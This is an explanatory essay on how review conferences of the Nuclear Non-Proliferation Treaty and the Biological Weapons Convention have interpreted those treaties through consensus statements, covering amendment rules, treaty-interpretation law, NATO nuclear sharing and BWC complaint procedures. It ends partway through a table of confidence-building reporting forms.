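# How review conferences reinterpret the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, and what their record implies for AI treaties

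## The two treaties and their review clauses

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which followed in 1972, bans biological weapons. The parties have never amended either treaty. Instead, they hold review conferences for each, usually every five years, where they examine how the treaty is working and try to agree, without a vote, on what it means and what to do next. Much of what governments now expect of one another under the two treaties comes from these conferences and is not in the original articles. Anyone who drafts an international agreement on artificial intelligence will face the same difficulty, because the text will stay fixed while the technology keeps changing.

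### The NPT: a bargain between unequal parties

The NPT entered into force in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

The NPT divides its parties into nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (UN disarmament office, UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). Five states meet this definition: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States (Hood, 2026, *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty’s Gordian Knot*). No state that first exploded a device after the cutoff can qualify, so India, which did so in 1974, could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon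 state.

Diplomats usually describe the treaty as having three pillars, the first of which is non-proliferation. Article I bars the five from handing nuclear weapons to anyone or helping a non-nuclear-weapon state to make them. Under Article II, all the other parties agree not to receive, make or acquire them. Article III requires those other parties, but not the five, to accept safeguards, meaning accounting and inspection of their nuclear material by the Vienna-based International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

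Article IV covers another pillar, peaceful use. It recognises an "inalienable right" to civilian nuclear energy and commits parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information.

The remaining pillar, disarmament, rests on Article VI, which obliges every party to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament. Hanson (2026), in *The 2026 Review Conference on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear*, treats this article as a concession that Washington, London and Moscow had to make to persuade other states to renounce the bomb permanently. Article VI sets no deadline or numerical targets for disarmament and provides for no inspectorate, whereas the duties of the non-nuclear-weapon states are definite and the IAEA checks them. Most disputes at NPT conferences stem from that imbalance.

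The NPT also contains an outdated provision. Article V promises non-nuclear-weapon states the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions at a charge "as low as possible", a service nobody offers today.

### The BWC: one rule for everyone

All parties to the BWC accept the same prohibition, with no privileged class. The treaty entered into force on 26 March 1975. By UNODA's count, it has 189 parties, and four more states have signed but not ratified it.

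Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention forbids parties to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. It also forbids weapons and delivery equipment designed to use such agents. Specialists call this a general-purpose prohibition because it depends on what the material is for, not on a list of banned organisms. A laboratory may keep a small stock of anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but a state that grew the same bacteria by the tonne, far beyond any medical need, would be in breach. The article also covers pathogens that did not exist in 1972, without any change to its wording. However, compliance is hard to judge from outside, because an organism and a fermenter look much the same whether their purpose is lawful or not.

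In return, parties promise each other the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for peaceful biology (Article X), and help if the UN Security Council decides that a violation has put one of them in danger (Article VII). Under Article II, they had nine months from entry into force to destroy existing stocks or divert them to peaceful use.

The Convention's narrow scope and weak controls date from its negotiation, recounted in the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*. Britain proposed in 1969 to deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones. The United States agreed, arguing that many states kept chemical weapons as a deterrent and would not give them up without reliable assurance about their rivals, while biological weapons posed fewer such problems. President Nixon unilaterally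 renounced biological warfare that November. The Soviet Union dropped its demand for a combined treaty in March 1971, and by August it and the United States had submitted identical drafts. The General Assembly commended the resulting convention by 110 votes to none. France abstained, partly because its representative thought the international controls inadequate.

### The clauses on change

The drafters of both treaties put amendment and review in separate clauses. An amendment changes the text and binds a state only once that state has ratified or accepted it. A review conference produces a statement whose legal weight is disputed.

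| | NPT | BWC |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing an amendment | Any party (Article VIII) | Any party (Article XI) |
| Conference to consider it | Obligatory if one-third of the parties ask | No provision |
| Approval | A majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state and every party on the IAEA's Board of Governors | No separate vote |
| Entry into force | Ratification by a majority that again includes all of those states | Acceptance by a majority of parties |
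| States bound | Those that ratify | Those that accept |
| First review | Five years after entry into force | Five years after entry into force, or sooner if a majority asks (Article XII) |
| Later reviews | At five-year intervals, if a majority asks | No provision |
| Subject of the review | Whether the treaty's purposes and provisions "are being realised" | The same, and also new science and technology |

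The last row matters most for a treaty about a technology that is still changing. Article XII of the BWC directs the conference to "take into account any new scientific and technological developments relevant to the Convention", while the NPT has no such instruction.

As the row on later reviews shows, practice has already gone beyond the treaties' wording. Read literally, the BWC requires only one review conference. Later ones have taken place because each conference arranged for the next. For example, the BWC Review Conference's *Final Document of the Seventh Review Conference* (2011) opens by citing the sixth conference's decision that the seventh should meet in Geneva no later than 2011. NPT parties strengthened their own five-year schedule with a decision in 1995.

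The BWC is formally easy to amend, but an amendment binds only the states that accept it. It enters into force once 95 of the 189 parties accept it, and no state has a veto. A government with an advanced biological industry could therefore decline and remain bound only by the old text, even though an amendment would often aim to change the conduct of such governments.

### What an NPT amendment would take

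The NPT is harder to amend, and the difficulty is easiest to see by following a proposal through Article VIII with present-day numbers.

1. A party sends its text to the three depositary governments (the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia), which circulate it to all the others.
2. At least 64 of the 191 parties ask for a conference, and the depositaries convene one.
3. At least 96 parties vote in favour. Abstentions and absences count against the proposal in practice, because the majority is of all parties and not of those in the room. The 96 must include all five nuclear-weapon states and every party that sat on the IAEA Board on the day the text circulated.
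4. At least 96 parties ratify, each through its own constitutional procedure, and the same states are indispensable again.
5. The amendment then binds the states that have ratified it. Up to 95 others may remain under the original text for as long as they like.

The Board requirement gives a veto to many states without nuclear weapons. The Board has 35 seats (IAEA, 2025). Energy News Africa's *IAEA Elects New Members To Its Governing Board* (2025) lists India and Pakistan among the members for 2025–26, but they have no vote on the NPT because they are not parties. Since the five nuclear-weapon states ordinarily hold Board seats, an amendment circulated to that Board would have faced 33 possible vetoes, 28 of them held by states without nuclear weapons, including Egypt, Brazil, Germany and Japan. The Board had only 23 members at first, according to Mayhew's *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (2026),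 so the number of possible vetoes has grown while the NPT's wording has stayed the same.

Ratification adds delay even when a treaty meets little opposition. Nixon sent the BWC to the Senate in August 1972, but a separate dispute over herbicides and riot-control agents held it up, and the Senate did not approve it until December 1974, when the vote was unanimous.

Unsurprisingly, no government has seriously tried to amend the NPT. A nuclear-weapon state has little reason to ratify a timetable for its own disarmament, and an IAEA Board member with a civilian nuclear industry can refuse stricter inspections. Governments probably also fear that proposing to change one article would invite demands to change the rest.

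Review conferences require less of a government than amendment does, which helps explain why states prefer them. To amend the treaty, a state whose approval is indispensable has to vote yes and then ratify the amendment at home. At a review conference, it only has to refrain from objecting, and the result is a political commitment that needs no ratification. The number of vetoes does not fully explain the preference, because any of the 191 parties can block consensus at a conference, while an amendment has 33 indispensable states.

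### How a conference works

The NPT contains almost nothing on procedure. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2023) describes a review process built up largely by custom. In each of the three years before a conference, a preparatory committee meets for two weeks, in Vienna, Geneva and New York in turn. It settles the agenda and the officers and is supposed to produce recommendations on substance, but it often cannot. *NPT Review Conference 2026* (2026), from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, records that none of the three sessions before the 2026 conference agreed on any recommendations.

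The conference lasts four weeks. Ministers and ambassadors give opening statements for three to five days. Three Main Committees then begin work, one on disarmament and security assurances, one on non-proliferation and regional questions, and one on peaceful uses and other matters. Smaller subsidiary bodies discuss specific issues such as the proposed Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. The chairs circulate draft reports after about a week of committee work and try to deliver agreed text to the conference president by the end of the third week.

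No Main Committee has adopted a substantive report since 2000, according to VCDNP. Even when delegations are close to agreement on peaceful uses, they hold back while disarmament or non-proliferation remains unsettled, because they cannot trade a concession they have already made. The president therefore combines the unagreed texts into a single draft and negotiates it through several channels at once, sometimes including a hand-picked group of 15 to 25 states, whose selection the excluded states resent. The final version goes to the full conference on the last day.

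Conference presidents have some freedom over the timing and form of drafts. *The Clock Ticks Down* (Elbahtimy 2026) describes how the first overall draft in 2022 came only in the last week, whereas the 2026 president, Do Hung Viet of Viet Nam, issued an early "Draft Zero" with 91 operative paragraphs. He went through four versions but did not put the text forward for adoption, making this the third NPT review conference in a row without a substantive result.

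A successful conference adopts a final document. Its substantive part normally reviews how parties have carried out the treaty and sets out what they should do next, though only the NPT conference of 2000 has agreed on both halves in full. In 2010 the president issued the review on his own authority, and the parties adopted only the action plan for future work. The final document also has a procedural part, on how the meeting was organised, which parties can adopt even when they fail to agree on the substantive part. They did so in 2015, according to the conference record reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026).

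BWC conferences are shorter and stick more closely to the treaty. The ninth ran for three weeks in Geneva in late 2022. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that the preparatory committee before it dealt with officers, a provisional agenda and draft rules. Delegates work through the Convention article by article, starting from what the last conference agreed. The working text of the 2011 conference reproduced the previous final document, with the paragraphs that someone wanted to change in bold. Agreed readings of the articles, known as additional understandings, therefore pass from one conference to the next unless a party reopens them.

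### Consensus, and the vote that nobody calls

*Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (2026), by Ebo and Prizeman, two UN disarmament officials, defines consensus as the absence of formal objection. A state can dislike half a text, let it through, and record its reservations afterwards. In talks on other subjects, some states have gone further and "dissociated" themselves from particular paragraphs without blocking the whole text. For the BWC, CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes the working test as whether each delegation thinks the good in a package outweighs the bad.

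In practice, consensus effectively gives each state at an NPT review conference a veto, as MP-IDSA writes, but the rules do not. If the president concludes that all efforts at consensus have failed, the rules provide for a 48-hour delay and then a vote. A proposal passes if it wins two-thirds of those present and voting, and if those votes are also a majority of the states taking part. If 150 states take part and 100 of them vote, 67 votes in favour would meet the first condition but not the second, which requires 76. The rules do not define when efforts at consensus are exhausted, which leaves that judgement largely to the president.

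No NPT conference has adopted a decision this way. Ebo and Prizeman report a prevailing view among states that an outcome without consensus would be politically weak, and they add that one opposed by the nuclear-weapon states might be impossible to carry out. The second reason is stronger, because a two-thirds majority can pass a paragraph on reducing arsenals, but only the states that own the arsenals can carry it out. That argument is weaker for questions that do not depend on the five nuclear-weapon states, such as reporting formats or the review process itself, yet parties have kept to consensus on those too. The BWC's conference rules, in a version posted by the Federation of American Scientists, also allow the president both to "ascertain consensus" and to "put questions to the vote".

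### An inspectorate on one side only

The largest practical difference between the treaties is that only the NPT relies on a permanent inspectorate, which belongs to the IAEA. IAEA staff verify that non-nuclear-weapon states keep their nuclear material in peaceful use, and when a state breaks its safeguards obligations, the Agency's Board can call for a remedy and report the case to the Security Council. The Board has found six states in non-compliance, according to NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. This work continues whether or not a review conference succeeds. It does not cover the disarmament obligation in Article VI, and no standing body checks whether the five nuclear-weapon states are disarming.

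The BWC has nothing comparable. A party that suspects a breach can consult the others under Article V or complain to the Security Council under Article VI. The Council's five permanent members, which are also the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states, can veto an investigation. The Convention's only permanent staff belong to the Implementation Support Unit, a small office that the 2006 review conference created. It updates the list of additional understandings and posts meeting documents, but it has no power to inspect anyone. CBW Events notes that critics often call the Convention weak for these reasons, and answers that biological weapons have not spread as widely as many commentators feared. That is fair, but it is hard to tell how much of this is due to the treaty and how much to the weapons' limited military appeal.

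The BWC has no standing body, so its parties depend heavily on the schedule of review conferences. The next one is due in 2027. In August 2026 the chair of the Working Group preparing proposals for that conference warned delegates that they might need to find a way for it to put the proposed measures into effect immediately, because anything it only started would have to wait until the following conference, in 2032.

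## When a conference statement changes what a treaty means

A review conference's statements can affect what the parties to a treaty owe one another, because international law requires anyone who interprets the treaty to consider what the parties have since agreed about its meaning. The statements can have this effect even though no parliament ratifies the conference's final document and the conference has no express power to bind anyone.

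### Two ways to settle a meaning

The rule comes from Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how states make, interpret and end treaties. An interpreter starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in the light of the treaty's purpose. Article 31(3) then adds two kinds of later evidence that the interpreter must take into account:

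- (a) "any subsequent agreement between the parties regarding the interpretation of the treaty", or regarding how its provisions apply;
- (b) "any subsequent practice in the application of the treaty" that establishes the parties' agreement on its interpretation.

Suppose a treaty closes a bay to foreign "vessels". If all the parties adopt a statement that seaplanes count as vessels, they have made a subsequent agreement under (a). If they adopt no statement, but all turn foreign seaplanes away for twenty years because they read "vessels" to include them, an interpreter may infer the same agreement from their conduct under (b).

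The Vienna Convention entered into force in 1980 and does not apply to earlier treaties, so it does not formally govern the NPT or the BWC. This makes little difference, because the same rules of interpretation are also customary law, which binds even states that have not joined the Convention, such as the United States and France.

The International Law Commission (2018), a UN body of legal experts, provides the fullest guide to Article 31(3) in the thirteen conclusions it adopted on later agreements and practice, with a long commentary. The conclusions are not a treaty. The UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2019) only takes note of them and commends them to the attention of states.

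The International Law Commission describes later agreements and practice as "authentic" means of interpretation because they show how the parties themselves understand their treaty, but it does not rank them above the text. One member, Rajput, wanted to give them even less prominence and, according to a Commission summary record, regarded them as an appendage to context.

A subsequent agreement can affect how a treaty is interpreted even if it is not legally binding. A judge must weigh it along with the treaty's text and purpose, but may still reach a different reading. Some conference statements therefore fall between binding law and political commitment. The International Law Commission expressly rejects the argument that if a treaty gives a conference no power to bind the parties, the conference's decisions must be purely political commitments.

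### Three tests for a conference text

Conclusion 11 deals with conferences of parties, and its commentary names the BWC and NPT review conferences as examples. The effect of a conference's decision depends first on the treaty and the conference's rules of procedure. Since neither treaty states what legal effect a final document has, an interpreter has to ask three questions about the document itself.

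**Did the parties agree?** Consensus means only that nobody formally objected, so it does not by itself prove that the parties agreed. In 2002, when the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity were considering guiding principles on invasive species, Australia formally objected, but the president declared the principles adopted and had the objection recorded. The UN Legal Counsel later advised that a party may join a consensus while declaring that it does not accept the substance of the text. The Commission concludes that such a decision is not a subsequent agreement, since Article 31(3) of the Vienna Convention requires all the parties to agree in substance. At most, an interpreter may use the decision as supplementary evidence under Article 32. The reservations that delegates read out after a final document has passed can therefore have legal consequences.

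**Did they agree on what a provision means?** Much of a final document records events, expresses concern or plans future work. The BWC's Implementation Support Unit defines an additional understanding to include both statements on what a provision means and recommendations on how to implement it. Statements on meaning fit Article 31(3)(a) easily, but recommendations often do not. For example, the parties to the World Health Organization's tobacco convention once listed taxes and licence fees as ways to pay for regulating tobacco products. No government had to adopt these options, but the parties implicitly accepted that each was compatible with the convention. The dispute over whether the NPT's disarmament steps of 2000 and 2010 are binding is partly about whether they interpret the treaty or only recommend ways to implement it.

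**Did the parties use terms that show they meant to interpret the treaty?** In 1991, BWC parties specified that Article I covers agents harmful to animals and plants as well as humans, which the Commission cites as an example of a subsequent agreement. By contrast, under the proposals in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), parties "are encouraged" to scan for dangerous technologies and "should consider" voluntary transparency measures. These terms recommend actions, so a government could ignore both proposals without misreading the Convention.

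Interpreters must take into account a statement that passes all three tests, but they may still give it little weight. Under Conclusion 9, the weight depends partly on how clear and specific the statement is. If states later apply the agreed reading without challenge, their practice reinforces it, whereas conflicting practice may indicate that they never meant to settle the point.

### The whaling judgment

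The International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) shows how the court treated resolutions that some parties had opposed. According to the court's *Summary of the Judgment of 31 March 2014*, Australia sued Japan in May 2010 over JARPA II, a large whaling programme. Japan relied on Article VIII of the 1946 whaling convention, which allows a government to license the killing of whales "for purposes of scientific research". Australia cited resolutions of the International Whaling Commission, in which all the parties sit, that favoured non-lethal research.

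The Court held that the Whaling Commission's recommendations are not binding, but may be relevant to interpretation when the members adopt them by consensus or unanimously. It noted, in a passage quoted in Filho's lecture slides, that many of the resolutions had passed without the support of all the parties, and in particular without Japan's. They were therefore neither a subsequent agreement on Article VIII nor practice that established one.

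Other resolutions and guidelines did have consensus support, but they only called for governments to consider whether non-lethal methods could achieve the research objectives. The Court declined to read into them a ban on lethal methods whenever an alternative existed. It did accept that parties should give "due regard" to such recommendations, because the convention obliges them to cooperate.

Australia won the case on other grounds. The Court found that JARPA II broke three provisions of the Schedule, which contains the convention's detailed rules, and ordered Japan to revoke the permits (Koh 2014, *ICJ Rules in Case Concerning Whaling in the Antarctic (March 31, 2014)*). Japan had not shown that the programme's design was reasonable for its stated research aims.

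Two of the judges gave contested resolutions some role. *Separate opinion of Judge Greenwood* treats the resolutions of a body that includes all the parties as part of their subsequent practice, and so as a possible aid to interpretation. *Separate opinion of Judge ad hoc Charlesworth* accepts that negative votes prevented most of the resolutions from proving the parties' agreement, but still attaches some consequence to them. A resolution adopted despite opposition therefore keeps some value, but it is weakest against the states that voted no, which are usually the ones whose conduct it aims to change.

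This gives NPT parties a legal reason, besides the political ones, not to use their power to vote. If two-thirds of them adopted a demanding reading of Article VI on disarmament over the objections of the nuclear-weapon states, that reading would not be a subsequent agreement, whereas a milder text that all parties accepted could be.

### Use of biological weapons: the 1996 understanding

Article I of the BWC does not list use among the acts it forbids. The omission had some justification, since the Geneva Protocol of 1925 already prohibited the use of biological weapons in war, and a state can hardly use a weapon it has never acquired.

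Still, the wording left room to argue about whether the Convention banned use. Several states had joined the Geneva Protocol while reserving a right to retaliate in kind. A government might also lawfully hold a small anthrax culture for vaccine research and then release it as a weapon. Because it had produced or acquired the culture lawfully, the case against it would depend on showing that retaining the culture became unlawful once the purpose changed. Iran proposed to close the gap by amending Article I and the Convention's title to mention use.

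The 1996 review conference took note of Iran's proposal and dealt with the problem by interpreting the treaty. Its final declaration affirmed that a party that uses biological agents or toxins for non-peaceful purposes, in any circumstances, effectively violates Article I.

The statement names a provision and identifies conduct that would breach it, so it clearly concerns the treaty's meaning and is worded as an interpretation. It is harder to judge whether the parties agreed, because Iran's proposal could suggest that at least one of them thought the existing text did not prohibit use. The International Law Commission cites an investment case in which a tribunal drew a similar inference. Bulgaria and Cyprus had tried and failed to renegotiate the dispute-settlement provisions of their investment treaty, and the tribunal concluded from this that they did not believe an existing clause already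 gave investors the wider access to arbitration that the claimant wanted. However, in a case between Qatar and Bahrain, the International Court of Justice held that two states' attempt to conclude a further agreement did not show that they thought one was legally necessary.

The Qatar case is the closer parallel. Iran, like the other parties, wanted the Convention to prohibit use, and it joined the consensus on the declaration. They disagreed about whether the text needed to state the prohibition explicitly. Later conferences, including the one in 2011, repeated the understanding, which also gave states that had joined since 1996 a chance to accept or contest it.

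Iran's amendment would have been firmer law than the understanding, but it would have expressly banned use only for the parties that accepted it. The others would have kept the old wording and could then have argued that the amendment proved their own text did not cover use. The understanding avoids that split, but an interpreter only has to take it into account and is not strictly bound to follow it.

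### Peaceful nuclear explosions: the 2000 reading of Article V

The NPT conference of 2000 faced the opposite problem. Article V still promised peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers had once proposed for digging canals and harbours, but most governments no longer wanted them. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, opened for signature in 1996, prohibits all nuclear explosions, including peaceful ones. The NPT parties affirmed in their final document that Article V is to be interpreted in the light of the test-ban treaty.

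The 2000 statement easily passes the test of wording, since the parties expressly said they were interpreting. They also named the provision and adopted the text by consensus. The statement was legally useful because the test-ban treaty has never entered into force. Article 31(3)(c) of the Vienna Convention requires interpreters to consider other rules of international law that apply between the parties, but a treaty not in force does not supply such a rule. The statement made the test ban relevant to the NPT anyway, even for NPT parties that had not ratified the test-ban treaty.

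However, the parties left the practical result unclear, because reading one provision "in the light of" another treaty does not delete it. A future review conference of the test-ban treaty could also recommend allowing peaceful explosions if no party objected, though the treaty would then have to be amended. The most natural reading is that Article V gives nobody a right to an explosion while the international community rejects all of them, so a government that demanded one today would have a very weak claim.

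The parties' choice of words suggests that they were interpreting Article V. So does the Commission's presumption that parties who reach a later agreement intend to interpret their treaty, not to change it. One could still object that the parties came close to merely agreeing not to apply Article V for a time, which under Conclusion 6 would not amount to taking a position on its meaning.

### Where interpretation ends

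That presumption gives conferences considerable freedom to interpret a treaty. The International Law Commission finds that states and courts allow parties wide scope to interpret their treaty by agreement, sometimes beyond the ordinary meaning of its words. Courts would rather accept a broad interpretation than declare that the parties have informally amended the treaty.

A 2011 decision under the Basel Convention on hazardous waste came close to amending the treaty rather than interpreting it. Amendments to the convention need acceptance by three-fourths of the parties "who accepted them", which leaves unclear which parties to count. The UN's lawyers counted the states that were parties at the time of each new acceptance, so the number of acceptances needed rose as states joined. In 2011 the parties decided to count only the states that were parties when the amendment was adopted, which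 fixed the number. They first debated whether this change required an amendment, and Japan accepted the decision for that one case only. Because the wording allowed both readings, the parties could plausibly present their choice as interpretation.

The law is less settled when parties act against the text without a formal decision. States negotiating the Vienna Convention voted 53 to 15, with 26 abstentions, to delete an article that would have let later practice modify a treaty. In 2010 the European Court of Human Rights nevertheless found strong indications that European states had, through practice, amended their human rights convention to prohibit the death penalty, which the text still allowed. It reasoned that nearly all of them had signed a protocol abolishing the penalty and all observed a moratorium. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, however, has rejected interpretations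 that would modify an obligation. The Commission concludes that whether practice can modify a treaty depends first on the treaty concerned, and that states have grown more reluctant to let informal methods bypass an amendment procedure. Part of the concern is that diplomats may replace the obligations that a legislature approved.

The scope for interpreting the NPT therefore varies from article to article. Parties can say a good deal about what "good faith" requires in disarmament talks, because the phrase is general. They could not declare India a nuclear-weapon state by interpretation, because India first exploded a device after the cutoff date in Article IX. A conference that changed that date by consensus would bypass the ratifications that Article VIII requires for amendments.

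### Withdrawal and silence

The parties together can replace an agreed interpretation with a new one, at least for the future, but a single party cannot cancel it. According to the Commission's commentary, good faith normally prevents a state from disowning expectations that a shared interpretation has created. An understanding that rests only on practice is less secure, because once a party clearly rejects it, later practice carries less weight.

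The consensus rule therefore protects old understandings as well as blocking new ones. If one government at a BWC conference wanted to withdraw the 1996 statement on use, any other government could block the withdrawal. An understanding also remains in place when later conferences fail to repeat it. The last three NPT conferences failed to agree on substance, so they did not adopt a different reading of Article V, and the reading from 2000 still stands.

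If no conference has settled a provision's meaning, governments rely on the text and on practice, and they may disagree indefinitely. *BWC Article X* (2025), an interview study that has not yet been peer reviewed, describes such a dispute over the BWC's article on peaceful cooperation. Since 1986, BWC conferences have called for more training, disease surveillance and vaccine production under the article. They have not defined how much cooperation it requires, so governments have no agreed standard to cite. Cuba, Iran and Venezuela argue that US sanctions violate the article, while the states they accuse reply that they cooperate extensively and do not restrict legitimate transfers.

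A party's silence can count as acceptance, but only when the circumstances call for a reaction. The WTO Appellate Body has suggested that this may happen when a state takes part in a forum that discusses a practice and does not respond. Courts seldom find that silence amounted to acceptance, but a delegation that disagrees with a reading at a review conference is safer if it objects on the record.

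### NATO nuclear sharing

The longest-running NPT dispute of this kind concerns the US nuclear bombs that independent analysts say are kept at bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. US forces guard the bombs in peacetime. Under NATO's sharing arrangements, allied air forces train to deliver some of them in a war if the US president authorises their use.

Articles I and II of the NPT ban the transfer of nuclear weapons, or of control over them, whether direct or indirect. The United States argues that stationing bombs abroad transfers neither the weapons nor control over them, and that the treaty would no longer govern transfers if NATO decided to go to war. The United States gave its allies this reading in 1967, during the negotiations, and published it when the treaty went to the Senate in 1968. Many non-aligned states reply that training and equipping allied pilots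 to drop the bombs already shares control indirectly. They also reject the claim that the treaty lapses in wartime, when a transfer would matter most.

The American statements cannot be a subsequent agreement, because they came before the treaty was concluded. They may be evidence of what the negotiators intended, but governments that took no part in those exchanges can fairly ask why the statements should bind them. NATO's practice is long and well known, and its members argue that other states joined the NPT in full knowledge of it. That argument would be strong if nobody had objected, but parties have repeatedly challenged the arrangements at review conferences, and the International Law Commission holds that conflicting positions rule out an agreement for as long as they last.

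On the text alone, NATO has the better case on nuclear sharing in peacetime, because the bombs remain in American custody. Its case for wartime sharing is weaker, because Article I contains no exception for war. A conference could settle the matter with one clear sentence, but the United States and its allies can block wording they oppose, and so can their critics.

Russia had long criticised the arrangements as a breach of the treaty. In 2023 it announced that it would station its own tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus, and defended the plan by saying that the United States had done the same in Europe for decades.

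## BWC understandings and confidence-building measures from 1980

Agreeing on what Article I prohibits has been easier for BWC parties than settling nuclear sharing has been for NPT parties. At the review conferences of 1980, 1986 and 1991, BWC parties stated by consensus that the Convention covers new kinds of biological agent. Finding out whether anyone was breaking the ban proved much harder. To do this, they set up a consultative meeting, which two governments have used, and an annual information exchange known as the confidence-building measures (CBMs).

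### Agents that did not exist in 1972

Shortly after the Convention opened for signature, biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, so its parties soon had to decide whether the text covered organisms made this way. The 1980 conference answered in one sentence that Article I had "proved sufficiently comprehensive" to cover recent developments. *New Scientific and Technological Developments of Relevance to the Fifth Review Conference* (Pearson, 2001) traces how later conferences made this statement more specific.

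In 1986 the parties expressed apprehension about developments in microbiology, genetic engineering and biotechnology, and reaffirmed that Article I applied to all of them. They declared that the Convention covers natural and artificial agents and toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", including synthetic copies of natural toxins. Including synthetic copies closed a possible loophole, because chemists can make saxitoxin, a poison found in shellfish, without using any living organism.

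The 1991 conference extended the understanding about agents that people have created to include agents they have altered. The parties also stated that open-air experiments with pathogens or toxins harmful to people, animals or plants are inconsistent with Article I if they have no peaceful justification. Including animals and plants mattered because some military programmes had targeted food supplies, and the United States had stockpiled a fungus that kills wheat. By 2006 the parties had a more general wording, that the Convention covers agents "whether they affect humans, animals or plants", and the 2011 Review Conference used it as its starting point.

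These statements allow a text from 1972 to cover synthetic biology, the design and construction of organisms or their parts. In 2002, researchers in New York announced that they had built infectious poliovirus from DNA fragments bought by mail order. If a government did the same for a weapon, it could not argue that a synthetic virus fell outside Article I, because the 1986 understanding covers artificially created agents regardless of how they are produced. The fragments might be covered even before anyone assembled them, because the 1996 conference extended the wording to the components of agents. The government would then have to show that the type and quantity of material had a peaceful justification, as it would for a natural virus.

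The same reasoning covers viruses designed with artificial intelligence, a subject the chair of the BWC Working Group raised in August 2026, according to CBW Events. It applies less clearly to the design itself, because a genetic sequence stored in a computer is not obviously a biological agent or a component of one. A government that used software to develop a weapon would still breach Article I, which forbids development as well as possession.

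Article I already covered every agent, but the parties kept repeating the point because each statement removes an excuse. A government that joined the consensus in 1986 cannot easily claim later that genetic engineering lies outside the treaty. When a statement lists particular fields, a government might argue that any other field is exempt, so the drafters used broad terms and wrote "inter alia" (among other things) before the list.

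The parties reached these conclusions with little shared scientific analysis. Only seven of them supplied papers on new science before the 1996 conference. Britain's was 11 pages long, while Finland's was a single line saying it had made no relevant developments. The lack of analysis probably did little harm because the wording on Article I was so general. But parties would need much better evidence to decide how to treat a particular technique.

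The parties adopted no final declaration at the 2001–02 review conference. They adopted none in 2022 either, so their latest agreed reading of Article I dates from 2016. That reading is worded generally enough to cover techniques that biologists have developed since.

### Two complaints under Article V

Agreeing on what the ban covers does not help much when one government accuses another of breaking it. In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The United States asked Moscow for an explanation in March 1980, while the first review conference was meeting, and Soviet officials blamed infected meat. Article V provides for consultation over such suspicions but sets out no procedure.

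The 1986 conference agreed that any party could request a consultative meeting open to all the others, and that it must convene promptly. In 1991 the parties added a timetable. The requesting state writes to the depositary governments, which inform the other parties and hold an informal meeting within 30 days to settle the arrangements. The formal meeting must open within 60 days of the request. Delegates can call on technical experts, suggest ways to clarify the facts, and start procedures within the United Nations, but they have no power to enter a laboratory.

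Cuba made the first request in 1997. It accused the United States of spreading *Thrips palmi*, an insect that damages crops, from a US government spraying aircraft that crossed the island on 21 October 1996. Cuban officials found an infestation in Matanzas province that December. The United States replied that the pilot had released smoke to show his position to a Cuban airliner. If Cuba had proved its account, the 1991 statement on plants would have made the release hard to defend as lawful.

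The parties met in Geneva from 25 to 27 August 1997, and several sent written assessments afterwards. In December the British chair, Ian Soutar, reported that they could not reach a definitive conclusion because the subject was technically complex and too much time had passed. The meeting took place ten months after the flight, and nobody had independent samples from the day it happened.

Russia made the second request in 2022, a few months after it invaded Ukraine. It alleged that the United States was supporting military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States and Ukraine denied this and said the laboratories worked on public health. The meeting opened on 26 August and resumed from 5 to 9 September, but the parties reached no consensus on its outcome, according to a 2024 report by the First Committee of the UN General Assembly.

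On 24 October Russia took its complaint to the Security Council under Article VI of the Convention and proposed a commission to investigate. The Council rejected the draft resolution on 2 November, with two votes in favour (Russia and China), three against (the United States, Britain and France) and ten abstentions. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, so the draft would have failed even if no permanent member had a veto.

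Neither case produced a finding. The consultative meetings worked by consensus and included both the accuser and the accused, so either could block a conclusion. The procedure does make the accused answer in front of the other parties, which can show how little support an allegation has, but it also gives governments a platform for weak accusations. Neither the United States nor Britain used it over the Soviet weapons programme, even after a defector described the programme to British officials in 1989; both pressed Moscow in private instead.

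### What governments declare

The 1986 conference also created the CBMs, which were meant to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions" before they led to accusations. Experts from 39 states met in Geneva the following spring to design the reporting forms and set an annual deadline of 15 April for returns covering the previous calendar year. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022) describes how the forms have changed.

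| Form | What a government reports | In use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A cover sheet, with boxes for "nothing to declare" and "nothing new to declare" | Since 1991 |
| A, part 1 | Laboratories with very high safety standards, or that specialise in work directly related to the Convention | Since 1986, in more detail since 1991 |
| A, part 2 | National programmes of defence against biological weapons | Since 1991 |
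| B | Outbreaks of disease that depart from the normal pattern | Since 1986, with changes in 1991 |
| C | How the government encourages scientists to publish relevant research | Since 1986 |
| D | Contacts between scientists, including joint research | 1986 to 2011 |
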